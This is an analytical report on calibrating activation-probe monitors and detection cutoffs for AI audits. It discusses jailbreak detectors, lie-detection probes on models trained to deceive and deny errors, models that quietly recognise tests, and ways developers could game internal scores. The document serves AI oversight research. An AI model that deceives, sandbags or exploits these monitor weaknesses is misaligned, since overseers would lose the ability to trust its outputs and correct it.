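The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the auditor might have drawn. Any one set may contain unusually low or high scores, and the true false-positive rate will then differ from 1%. If the cutoff is the *k*-th highest of *n* harmless scores and there are no ties, the true rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. This follows from a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use calibration data to guarantee error rates. For a limit of 1%, the distribution gives these ranges:

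| Harmless requests | Cutoff | Lower 95% bound on the true rate | Upper 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd highest | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.8% | 1.2% |

With 200 requests per model, one model could have a true rate of 0.2% and another 2.4%, even though the auditor followed the same procedure for both. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a limit of 1% or 5%, but not for very strict limits. At a limit of 0.1%, the cutoff is the highest of the 1,000 scores, and the upper bound on the true rate is 0.3%.

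Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, object that a guarantee about the average is of little use to someone with one small calibration set. They propose a guarantee for each individual set. Under their approach, the auditor would choose a cutoff that keeps the true error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 requests, the cutoff would be the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. With 200 requests, even the highest score isn't enough, and the auditor needs at least 299 requests. This method sets a higher cutoff, so it misses more harmful requests.

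The auditor has to test the cutoff, like a concept direction, on fresh requests. A signal-processing paper, *Information-Geometric Detection via Local SPD Structure Fields in the Time–Frequency Domain*, uses one set of data to choose its cutoff, a second to check the false-alarm rate and a third to measure detection.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Two models with the same false-positive rate can differ greatly in how many harmful requests the detector catches. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the true-positive rate is

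Φ(*d* − *z*)

where *d* is the separation score, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and *z* depends on the permitted false-positive rate (1.64 for 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%).

| Separation score | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

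At a limit of 1%, a detector would catch about twice as many harmful requests in a model with a separation score of 3 as in one with a score of 2. This ratio tends to grow as the limit gets stricter. If real scores don't follow bell curves, the differences can be much larger.

### Curated prompts and real traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The detectors use activations or gradients to spot jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. For each detector and model, the researchers set a cutoff for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users:

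| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

The cutoff was too low because the curated Dolly prompts received lower scores than real ones. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because other Dolly prompts were among the harmless examples used to build the detectors. Sampling error can't explain most of the high false-positive rates, since chance would rarely take a measured rate above about 9%. The number of calibration prompts doesn't explain them either, because the rate was lower when the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat.

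Calibrating on the wrong data also gave the models unequal error rates. All four were supposed to have a 5% error rate, but MTK's actual rate was more than twice as high on Mistral as on Llama 3, and GradSafe's was almost four times as high on Mistral as on Llama 2. Moving from curated to real prompts raises scores by different amounts in different models, so an auditor can't correct for it with one common factor. Cutoffs chosen on one set of real conversations worked better on another set, though not perfectly.

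### Unequal detection after recalibration

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought its false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but lowered its detection rate. On Llama 2, the average detection rate across 12 types of attack fell from 96.5% with the Dolly cutoff to 57.0%. Much of the earlier detection had depended on a cutoff that also produced more false alarms.

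The models still differed after recalibration:

| Model | MTK's AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 1% limit | Actual false positives at the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 2.0% |

Vicuna has the lowest detection rate at the 5% limit and the highest at the 1% limit. Some of the reversal may come from Vicuna's higher actual false-positive rate, shown in the last column, but an auditor ranking these models by protection could still get a different order depending on the limit. None of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on any model at the 1% limit.

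Averages also hide large differences between types of attack. At the 5% limit, MTK caught one type 0.2% of the time on Llama 3 and every time on Mistral, although its AUROC for that type was high on both models, at 0.918 and 0.981. If the scores of attacks and harmless requests followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.918 would mean catching about 63% of the attacks. The rate can be as low as 0.2% because attack scores can bunch together just below the cutoff. For example, if every attack scored higher than 92% of harmless requests, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a cutoff at the 95th percentile of harmless requests would miss every attack.

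The contrast between Llama 3 and Mistral is less stable than it looks. MTK compares each request with 1,600 labelled reference prompts, which are selected using a random seed. Over 50 seeds, the median detection rate for this attack on Mistral was only 30.3%. With the test attacks unchanged, redrawing the reference prompts moved the rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Small errors in the cutoff can matter just as much. On Llama 2, detection of the same attack type rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. In a small audit, sampling error could easily shift the false-positive rate by that much. If an auditor uses 200 calibration requests to set a cutoff for a 5% rate, the true rate will be between about 2.7% and 7.7% nine times out of ten.

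MTK's results also show that a score based on the order of nearest neighbours doesn't guarantee similar detection across models. MTK uses the order in which harmful and harmless reference prompts appear among a request's neighbours, not their distances, so differences in activation scale can't explain why its results vary so much between models. The comparison isn't a clean test of a common nearest-neighbour metric, because each model had its own reference prompts and MTK detects unusual patterns across layers rather than counting harmful neighbours.

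Changing the reference prompts helped some models and harmed another. When the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples resembling the missed attack, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 attack types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of that attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

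The attackers in this study didn't know about the detectors or try to evade them, so detection could be worse in practice.

### Lie detectors on 31 models

The UK AI Security Institute has tested per-model calibration on a much wider range of models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Three use a classifier trained separately for each model. Two of these are probes on activations, and the third uses the probabilities of yes and no answers to unrelated follow-up questions. The researchers set each cutoff so that the classifier flagged 1% of ordinary answers to prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The fourth detector is another language model that grades the transcript, including the written reasoning, and flags a lie at a fixed cutoff of 8 out of 10.

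The researchers first told the models to lie about facts the models knew. They then measured each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of honest answers not flagged, so chance is 0.5. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71.

Setting each model's cutoff at the same false-positive rate would tend to protect users of weaker models less. One of the probes, which follows a method from Apollo Research, had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on Qwen3 4B and 0.95 on Qwen3.5 27B. If its false-positive rate had stayed at exactly 1% on the test questions, it would have caught about 29% of the lies from Qwen3 4B and 91% of those from Qwen3.5 27B.

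Capability doesn't account for all the differences. On Gemma 4 31B, the Apollo probe scored 0.95, while a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?" scored 0.68. On Qwen3.6 27B, the second probe did slightly better, 0.88 against 0.84. An auditor who required the same probe for every model would get poor results on some of them, even if each model's cutoff were perfectly calibrated.

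Detection was much worse when the lying came from training than when it came from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues made 13 altered versions of two Qwen models, such as one that makes deliberate mistakes in maths and denies it. They kept only answers in which the written reasoning showed that the model had the information it was hiding. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, even though the researchers had trained and calibrated it separately for each one.

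The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers most of the time. But this ranking is too weak for a strict cutoff. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch 8.5% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. A looser cutoff could raise balanced accuracy to about 0.68, but it would flag about a third of honest answers.

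The detector that read the written reasoning did best on the models trained to lie, at 0.82. That comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the lie.

### An error in the calibration step

The Apollo probe also shows that a detail of the calibration can greatly change the detection rate. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method scores each answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the cutoff should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores from all the answers. With the correct cutoff, detection on a set of roleplay scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

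Pooling tokens from all answers can set the cutoff too low. Suppose a calibration set has 98 harmless answers of 500 tokens, in which every token scores 1, and two harmless answers of 20 tokens, in which every token scores 4. The short answers contribute only 0.08% of the tokens, so the pooled 99th percentile is 1. The detector then flags both short answers, a false-positive rate of 2% instead of the intended 1%. If the percentile were calculated over whole answers, the cutoff would be 4 and the detector would flag neither. Anyone setting a limit on false positives therefore has to specify whether it applies to tokens, answers or conversations.

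### Perfect ranking and chance-level decisions

Sometimes the ranking is fine and the cutoff is the only problem. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied three models that use software tools. They trained probes on activations recorded while a model judged whether an action was allowed, then applied them to activations recorded while the same model chose what to do. The table gives results at one layer of each model:

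| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old cutoff | Balanced accuracy, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

A shift in all the scores would produce this pattern. Suppose the cutoff is 0, and unsafe actions score 2 and safe ones −2 when the model is judging. If every score is 5 higher when the model is choosing, unsafe actions score 7 and safe ones 3. The probe still ranks every unsafe action above every safe one, but it flags everything until the auditor moves the cutoff to 5. Chen and colleagues changed only the cutoff, using 12 scenarios to choose it and 48 others to test it.

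Although this shift was between two settings within one model, it is still a problem for per-model calibration, because a cutoff that works when a model answers questions may fail when the same model acts as an agent. Resetting the cutoff also looks more effective here than it usually would be. In a harder test on kinds of scenario absent from the probes' training data, the best AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These scores are too low for any cutoff to give nearly perfect decisions.

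### The wording behind the probe

Calibrating each model separately doesn't make the probes comparable. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations on the same factual statements under an instruction to be honest and one to be deceptive. The researchers varied the statements, the layer, the tokens and the wording of the instructions. The wording explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes ranked deceptive answers, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

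The best wording for the training instructions depended on the kind of deception. On a test in which models are pressured to contradict facts they know, a probe trained with standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. With a quantile cutoff, an auditor who checked only false alarms would have missed the first probe's failure. If the scores for honest answers and lies followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.374 that flagged 1% of honest answers would catch only about 0.3% of lies.

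Across ten tests, the single best wording raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each test raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the wordings after seeing the results.

A wording that works better for one model may also work worse for another. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues. The probe's balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5 27B, a model of the same size from the previous generation. If a rule lets each developer choose the wording, the comparison partly reflects how well they chose. If it prescribes one wording, that wording will suit some models better than others.

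### Production probes at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic both use probes to monitor their commercial models, but they choose cutoffs differently. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each cutoff to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The data for choosing the cutoff contained only ordinary requests and short attacks, so in effect the method accepted one extra percentage point of false positives only if it reduced missed attacks by at least ten points.

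This method wouldn't give different models the same false-positive rate. If scores follow bell curves, the best cutoff under these weights for a model with a separation score of 2 gives 1.6% false positives and catches 44% of attacks. For a model with a separation score of 4, which is easier to monitor, the best cutoff gives 0.5% false positives and catches 92% of attacks.

Kramár and colleagues selected one probe for further tests. At its chosen cutoff, it flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. A detector's false-positive rate therefore depends on the mix of requests used to measure it. Prompt length mattered even more. The researchers set the cutoffs without any long prompts, then tested harmless prompts of up to about a million tokens. One probe design flagged none of them and another flagged 82%.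 The second design adds up the highest token scores it finds, so longer texts give it more chances of a false alarm.

Google's researchers also tested a system with two cutoffs on the probe's score. It allows requests that score below the lower cutoff, flags those above the higher one and sends the rest to a language model to classify. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower measured error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large.

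Anthropic's approach is closer to the quantile rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic chose cutoffs for its first system against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic searched for the cutoffs that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within three limits. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. On Anthropic's own traffic, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

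Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrated later classifiers to a stricter limit of 0.1% on WildChat. Three systems calibrated this way, all built from language models that read the text, refused 0.036% to 0.073% of production traffic. Unlike in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, the false-alarm rate was lower in production than on the calibration data, but the three systems' refusal rates still differed by a factor of two.

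The newest system in that paper starts with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe, and flagged 0.05% of the traffic. The probe can have a loose cutoff because its false alarms only add some computation.

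### Fixing the detection rate instead

In an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's cutoff to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted that it would send about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. An auditor could similarly set each model's cutoff to give the same true-positive rate, and let the false-positive rate vary.

Setting each model's cutoff to catch the same share of harmful requests equalizes missed attacks but leaves false alarms unequal. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests would also flag 24% of harmless requests in a model with a separation score of 2, 4% at a score of 3 and 0.3% at a score of 4. Separate cutoffs can equalize both error rates across models only if the detector separates the two groups equally well in every model.

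Fixing the detection rate also requires realistic examples of what the auditor wants to catch. For jailbreaks, auditors can collect attacks, though new types will keep appearing. For lying, Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that a cutoff set on examples made by instructing a model to lie would miss most lies in a model trained to deceive. Harmless requests are much easier to collect, which is a good practical reason to set cutoffs by false-positive rate. But models with the same false-positive rate can have different detection rates, so the auditor still has to measure detection in each model.

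## Writing the audit rule: reference models, reporting and checks

Whoever drafts an audit rule has to choose which quantity to hold fixed across models. If the rule fixes the score threshold, the error rates can vary between models. If it fixes the false-positive rate, the detection rate can still vary. The drafter also has to decide who supplies the test material and who checks the developer's figures.

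### Laws and standards in December 2026

No law or standard appears to set a cutoff on an internal metric. The EU AI Act does set one threshold for all general-purpose models, but it is on training compute. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An operation, such as one multiplication, counts the same in every model, while internal metrics have no such common unit.

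Compute is still only a proxy for danger. A developer with a better training method can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so in the equation *x* = *a* + *b*·*q*, where *x* is compute and *q* is dangerous capability, the slope *b* differs between developers and changes over time. The Act allows for this: a provider above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Crossing the threshold gives the provider extra duties but does not ban the model.

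The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more about responsibility than measurement. As Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, signatories must decide who assesses their management of systemic risk and report the results to the board. By contrast, organisations that follow TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, turn the requirements for each AI system into metrics and thresholds for that system, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. They repeat the assessment on a schedule or after events such as a model update, and the evidence can include model parameters. An internal metric would fit this scheme, but each system would have its own threshold.

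The US standards agency NIST found no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI systems in use. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) cites this finding from NIST's report AI 800-4 and notes that the EU already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 similarly requires documented monitoring processes. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models (Help Net Security, *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, 2026).

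The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats monitorability as a matter of degree. Its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines it as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that little is known about their limits. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI hopes to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to mandate requirements.

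Interest in looking inside models is growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic is working on white-box monitors partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A rule that failed a model on an internal score alone would rely on them more than Anthropic does.

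### Five forms of rule

A drafter could choose among at least five forms of rule:

| Rule | What has to be comparable | Main cost | Who should hold the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw score for every model | The whole scale | A few dozen prompts and access to activations | The auditor, in secret |
| One null-calibrated score | The unit, since calibration supplies the zero | The same, plus about 200 shuffles | The auditor, who also fixes the number of prompts |
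| One error rate on a shared test set | Error rates | Thousands of harmless requests and hundreds of realistic harmful ones, with regular replacements | An independent body |
| A limit on change from the developer's approved model | Scores of related models | A trusted copy of every approved model | The auditor, with proof of the approved model's identity |
| Disclosure with no cutoff | Nothing, unless readers rank the models | Verifying the reports | The developer, with outside checks |

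A raw score is easy to measure but requires the strongest assumption, that a score of 3.5 means the same amount of safety in every model. A developer could reach that score by training a model to place harmful and harmless requests further apart internally while leaving its answers unchanged. A developer that knew the test prompts could do this for those prompts alone.

Null calibration removes the advantage that some models get from chance, but it doesn't prevent this kind of training. A rule that avoided the question of units by requiring only an above-chance score would be nearly useless for safety, because even base models without safety training can separate harmful from harmless requests.

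A rule based on error rates needs no common unit. It might require a detector to flag at most 1% of harmless requests and catch at least 60% of harmful ones, with a separate cutoff for each model. The rule's value then depends heavily on the test set. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) classes four of seven public compliance benchmarks as "lexically degenerate", which suggests that many of the answers can be predicted from wording alone. On such a benchmark, a detector that responded only to keywords could meet the limits in every model. A developer could also train on the test requests if it obtained them, so an independent body would have to keep them secret.

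Test material can also become outdated. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Those that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were somewhat useful for ranking models, but they didn't show how often a model would respect warnings in production.

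### Limiting change from an approved model

A limit on change compares a model only with its own approved version. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* tested this approach on 57 public models whose refusals someone had removed and 37 with harmless edits, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. One signal is the ratio

(harmful average − harmless average) in the new model / the same difference in the reference model

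with both differences measured along the reference model's refusal direction. The ratio is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 as it disappears. A second signal measures how much of the change in the weights lies along a single direction, which is high for many targeted edits. The table shows how well each method worked on a family that played no part in setting its cutoff:

| Method | Altered models caught | Harmless edits flagged | Balanced accuracy |
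|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger's scanner, fixed score | 35% | 6% | 0.65 |
| Messenger's scanner, compared with a reference | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Ratio of differences | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Ratio and weight signal combined | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

Having a reference model was not enough by itself. Comparing the scanner's score with a baseline caught a few more altered models but flagged three times as many harmless edits, so balanced accuracy fell slightly. The ratio worked much better, though it flagged more than a quarter of the harmless edits. The combined method applies one cutoff to several families fairly successfully, but that cutoff is for how much a model has changed, not how safe it is. With only 94 models, the combined method's true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%.

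A developer that made its model safer might fail this audit, because the weight signal responds to added refusal as well as removed refusal. None of the harmless edits was an attempt to strengthen safety. The audit would also miss a flaw if the developer could nominate a reference model with the same flaw. To prevent this, the auditor needs proof of where the reference came from, such as a digital fingerprint of the weights signed by the original publisher.

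The rule must also specify which approved version each release is compared with. If each release may score up to 20% below the previous one, the score can fall by 67% over five releases, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. Comparing every release with the first approved version prevents this, but the comparison becomes harder to interpret once the developer changes the architecture.

### Disclosure without a cutoff

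A rule can require disclosure without agreement on what score is safe. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies disclose their models' "opaque serial depth", roughly the number of consecutive steps a model can compute without producing readable text. Outside evaluators would help companies produce verified reports covering all near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Redwood thinks the evaluators might not need to see the architectures, because employee interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough. An activation score would be harder to verify this way, because an employee may know how many layers a model has but not whether someone measured the score at ten layers and reported only the best result.

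Readers are likely to compare published numbers even if the rule sets no cutoff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI published how well its successive base models predict text, invited other developers to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace AI progress. The measure is computed from output probabilities, so it isn't an internal metric, but it raises the same question about test data. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, which makes it harder for other developers to train on the text but also prevents them from running the same test. A third party could solve this by keeping the test text private and running every developer's models on it.

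### One audit under all five rules

Three invented models, Ash, Beech and Cedar, show how much the choice of rule can matter. Their true separation scores are 2, 3 and 2.5. The auditor uses the same 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests to find the concept direction and to measure the models. Ash has an effective dimension of 100 and the other two have 25, so its average score with shuffled labels is 3.16, compared with 1.58 for the others. For the error-rate rule, an independent body supplies a much larger test set, and the scores follow bell curves.

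| Rule | Ash | Beech | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 3.2 | 3.74, pass | 3.39, pass | 2.96, fail |
| At least 1 above the average shuffled score | 0.58, fail | 1.81, pass | 1.38, pass |
| At least 60% detection at 1% false positives | 37%, fail | 75%, pass | 57%, fail |
| Within 20% of the approved version's raw score | −4%, pass | −3%, pass | +29%, fail |
| Publish the scores | complies | complies | complies |
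| *Harmful requests the model answers* | 6% | 45% | 8% |

Ash has the highest raw score mostly because of chance. Cedar fails the limit on change because it has improved, from 2.30 in its approved version to 2.96. It would pass a limit that applied only to decreases. Cedar's failure under the error-rate rule is uncertain, because with 200 harmful test requests, a measured rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate from 50% to 64%. Narrowing that margin to three points either way would take about 1,000 harmful requests.

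Beech passes every rule, yet it answers 45% of harmful requests. Its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones well. Its approved version also separated them well and often answered the harmful ones. This is plausible, since Llama 3.1 8B passed Messenger's scanner and complied with 57% of harmful requests.

The error-rate rule is still useful because it measures how well a monitor would work on each model. Suppose the developer blocks every request that the monitor flags, and the monitor is equally likely to miss a request whether or not the model would answer it. Beech then answers 45% × 25%, or about 11%, of harmful requests despite the monitor. Ash answers 4% and Cedar 3%, although both failed the error-rate rule. The real figures could be higher, because a model may be more likely to answer the requests that its monitor misses.

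A drafter who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers could therefore limit this combined rate, using both behavioural tests and the internal metric as evidence. Behavioural tests alone would not be enough, because the models that Jiang and colleagues altered kept refusing harmful requests until someone added a vector to their activations.

All three developers comply with the disclosure rule, but a newspaper that ranked the models by raw score would mistakenly put Ash first. To make that mistake less likely, the rule could require developers to publish the shuffled score, the number of requests and both error rates beside the raw score. Developers would also have to state the formula, layer and token position so that an auditor could repeat the measurement.

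### How blood-clotting tests got a common scale

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem. Patients who take warfarin or a related drug need regular blood tests, because too low a dose can allow dangerous clots and too high a dose can cause bleeding. A laboratory adds a reagent called thromboplastin to the patient's plasma and measures how long it takes to clot. The same plasma clots at different speeds with different reagents, so laboratories convert the time to the international normalized ratio:

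INR = (patient's time / normal time)^ISI

The normal time is the average for healthy people, and the ISI (international sensitivity index) corrects for the reagent. Suppose a patient's plasma takes 2.0 times as long as normal to clot in one laboratory, whose reagent has an ISI of 1.5, and 2.83 times as long in another, whose reagent has an ISI of 1.0. Both laboratories report an INR of 2.83, because 2.0^1.5 is 2.83.

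Taking logarithms gives the equation *x* = *a* + *b*·*q* again:

log(patient's time) = log(normal time) + (1/ISI) · log(INR)

Each reagent has its own intercept and slope, as each AI model does, but a laboratory can measure both for a reagent. It finds the intercept by testing blood from at least 20 healthy people. To find the slope, it tests the same blood samples with the new reagent and with a reference reagent.

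Van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization International Standard*. Eight operators in four European laboratories each tested fresh plasma from 20 healthy people and 60 patients, using the proposed reference reagent and the existing one. They plotted the logarithms of the two clotting times against each other and multiplied the slope of the line by the existing reagent's ISI of 1.11. The eight results ranged from 1.04 to 1.12 and averaged 1.08.

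The operators had trained together, which probably explains why they agreed more closely than operators in earlier studies. Van der Helm and colleagues also checked that one line fitted both patients and healthy people. Using a line fitted to the patients alone changed the INR by at most 4.6%, within the World Health Organization's limit of 10%.

A common scale needs maintenance. The World Health Organization used to keep separate reference reagents made from human and rabbit material, and their ISIs grew further apart with each replacement. It is now switching to a single reference reagent, and the UK's medicines regulator has filled more than 23,000 containers with it, a supply that should last at least 20 years.

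Reference materials can also behave differently from real samples. The operators tested four freeze-dried plasmas, which are easier to store than fresh ones. Calibrating on these would have produced an ISI of 1.24 instead of 1.08. A laboratory using this value would report an INR of about 3.5 for a patient whose true INR was 3.0, the top of the usual target range. A material is commutable if it gives the same response as routine samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs*, stress that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of measurement procedures.

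The INR is also less reliable for people who don't take warfarin-type drugs. These drugs lower several clotting factors more or less together, so one number can describe their effect. In advanced liver disease, the factors fall unevenly. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reagents can then disagree by about 0.7 INR units. A separate calibration for liver patients still left a disagreement of 8% to 12% at INRs above 2. The paper also recommends evaluating the reagent and the instrument together, because instruments detect clots in different ways. The equivalent for an AI audit would be to calibrate the metric together with the layer, token position and code used to measure it.

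### Reference models and model organisms

Laboratories can calibrate a reagent by dividing one blood sample between two tests, but an auditor can't take one model's resistance to harmful requests and measure it again in another architecture. The auditor would instead need several models on each architecture whose resistance is already known from another source, such as extensive behavioural tests. These could include the developer's approved model and model organisms, which researchers have trained to have a known flaw.

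With one organism and one approved model, the conversion is simple. The auditor assigns 0 to a model without safety training and 1 to the approved model, and gives a new model the value

(new score − untrained score) / (approved score − untrained score)

Suppose the untrained and approved models of one architecture score 1.0 and 5.0. A new model that scores 4.0 gets a value of 0.75. If the untrained and approved models of another architecture score 3.0 and 4.0, a new model that scores 3.8 gets 0.80, although its raw score is lower.

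This conversion fails if the metric barely responds to the flaw. In Messenger's tests, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B scored 4.66 and the weakened version 4.54. If the weakened version served as the zero point, the denominator would be 0.12, and an error of 0.1 in a new model's score would change its converted value by 0.83. Clotting times don't have this problem, because warfarin clearly lengthens them with every reagent in use.

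An auditor also can't tell from two models whether the score rises in a straight line between them. That would require organisms with intermediate amounts of the flaw, just as the laboratories used patients with INRs from 1.5 to 4.0. Ten organisms on each of 20 architectures would mean training and testing 200 models, and each new architecture would add ten more.

Model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw, may differ from models whose flaws arose naturally. One of the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested worked well on lies told on instruction but was close to chance on lies that came from training. Both kinds of lie were artificial, and lies that arose unintentionally might look different again. A calibration based on one kind of model organism could therefore be badly wrong for naturally flawed models, which are the ones that matter most.

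Researchers already use model organisms to evaluate tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tested a method that translates activations into text. AI agents investigated an intentionally misaligned model more successfully with the method than without it. The researchers knew the model's flaw, so they could check the agents' answers. They also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, and the results suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Nobody had planted that belief, so the researchers had to look for support from other methods.

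Auditors might be able to identify unsuitable organisms with a version of the laboratories' commutability test. Van der Helm and colleagues compared the two reagents on fresh plasma and calculated the range in which 95% of new samples should fall. The freeze-dried plasmas fell outside that range. An auditor could similarly compare two metrics across ordinary models of one architecture, then check whether the organisms fit the pattern. This requires many ordinary models with different amounts of the flaw, and there may be none for rare flaws such as covert deception.

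### Who runs the checks

Any rule with secret test data needs an auditor that both developers and regulators trust. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet defines a rigorous AI audit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who work alongside employees may become reluctant to criticise them. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents.

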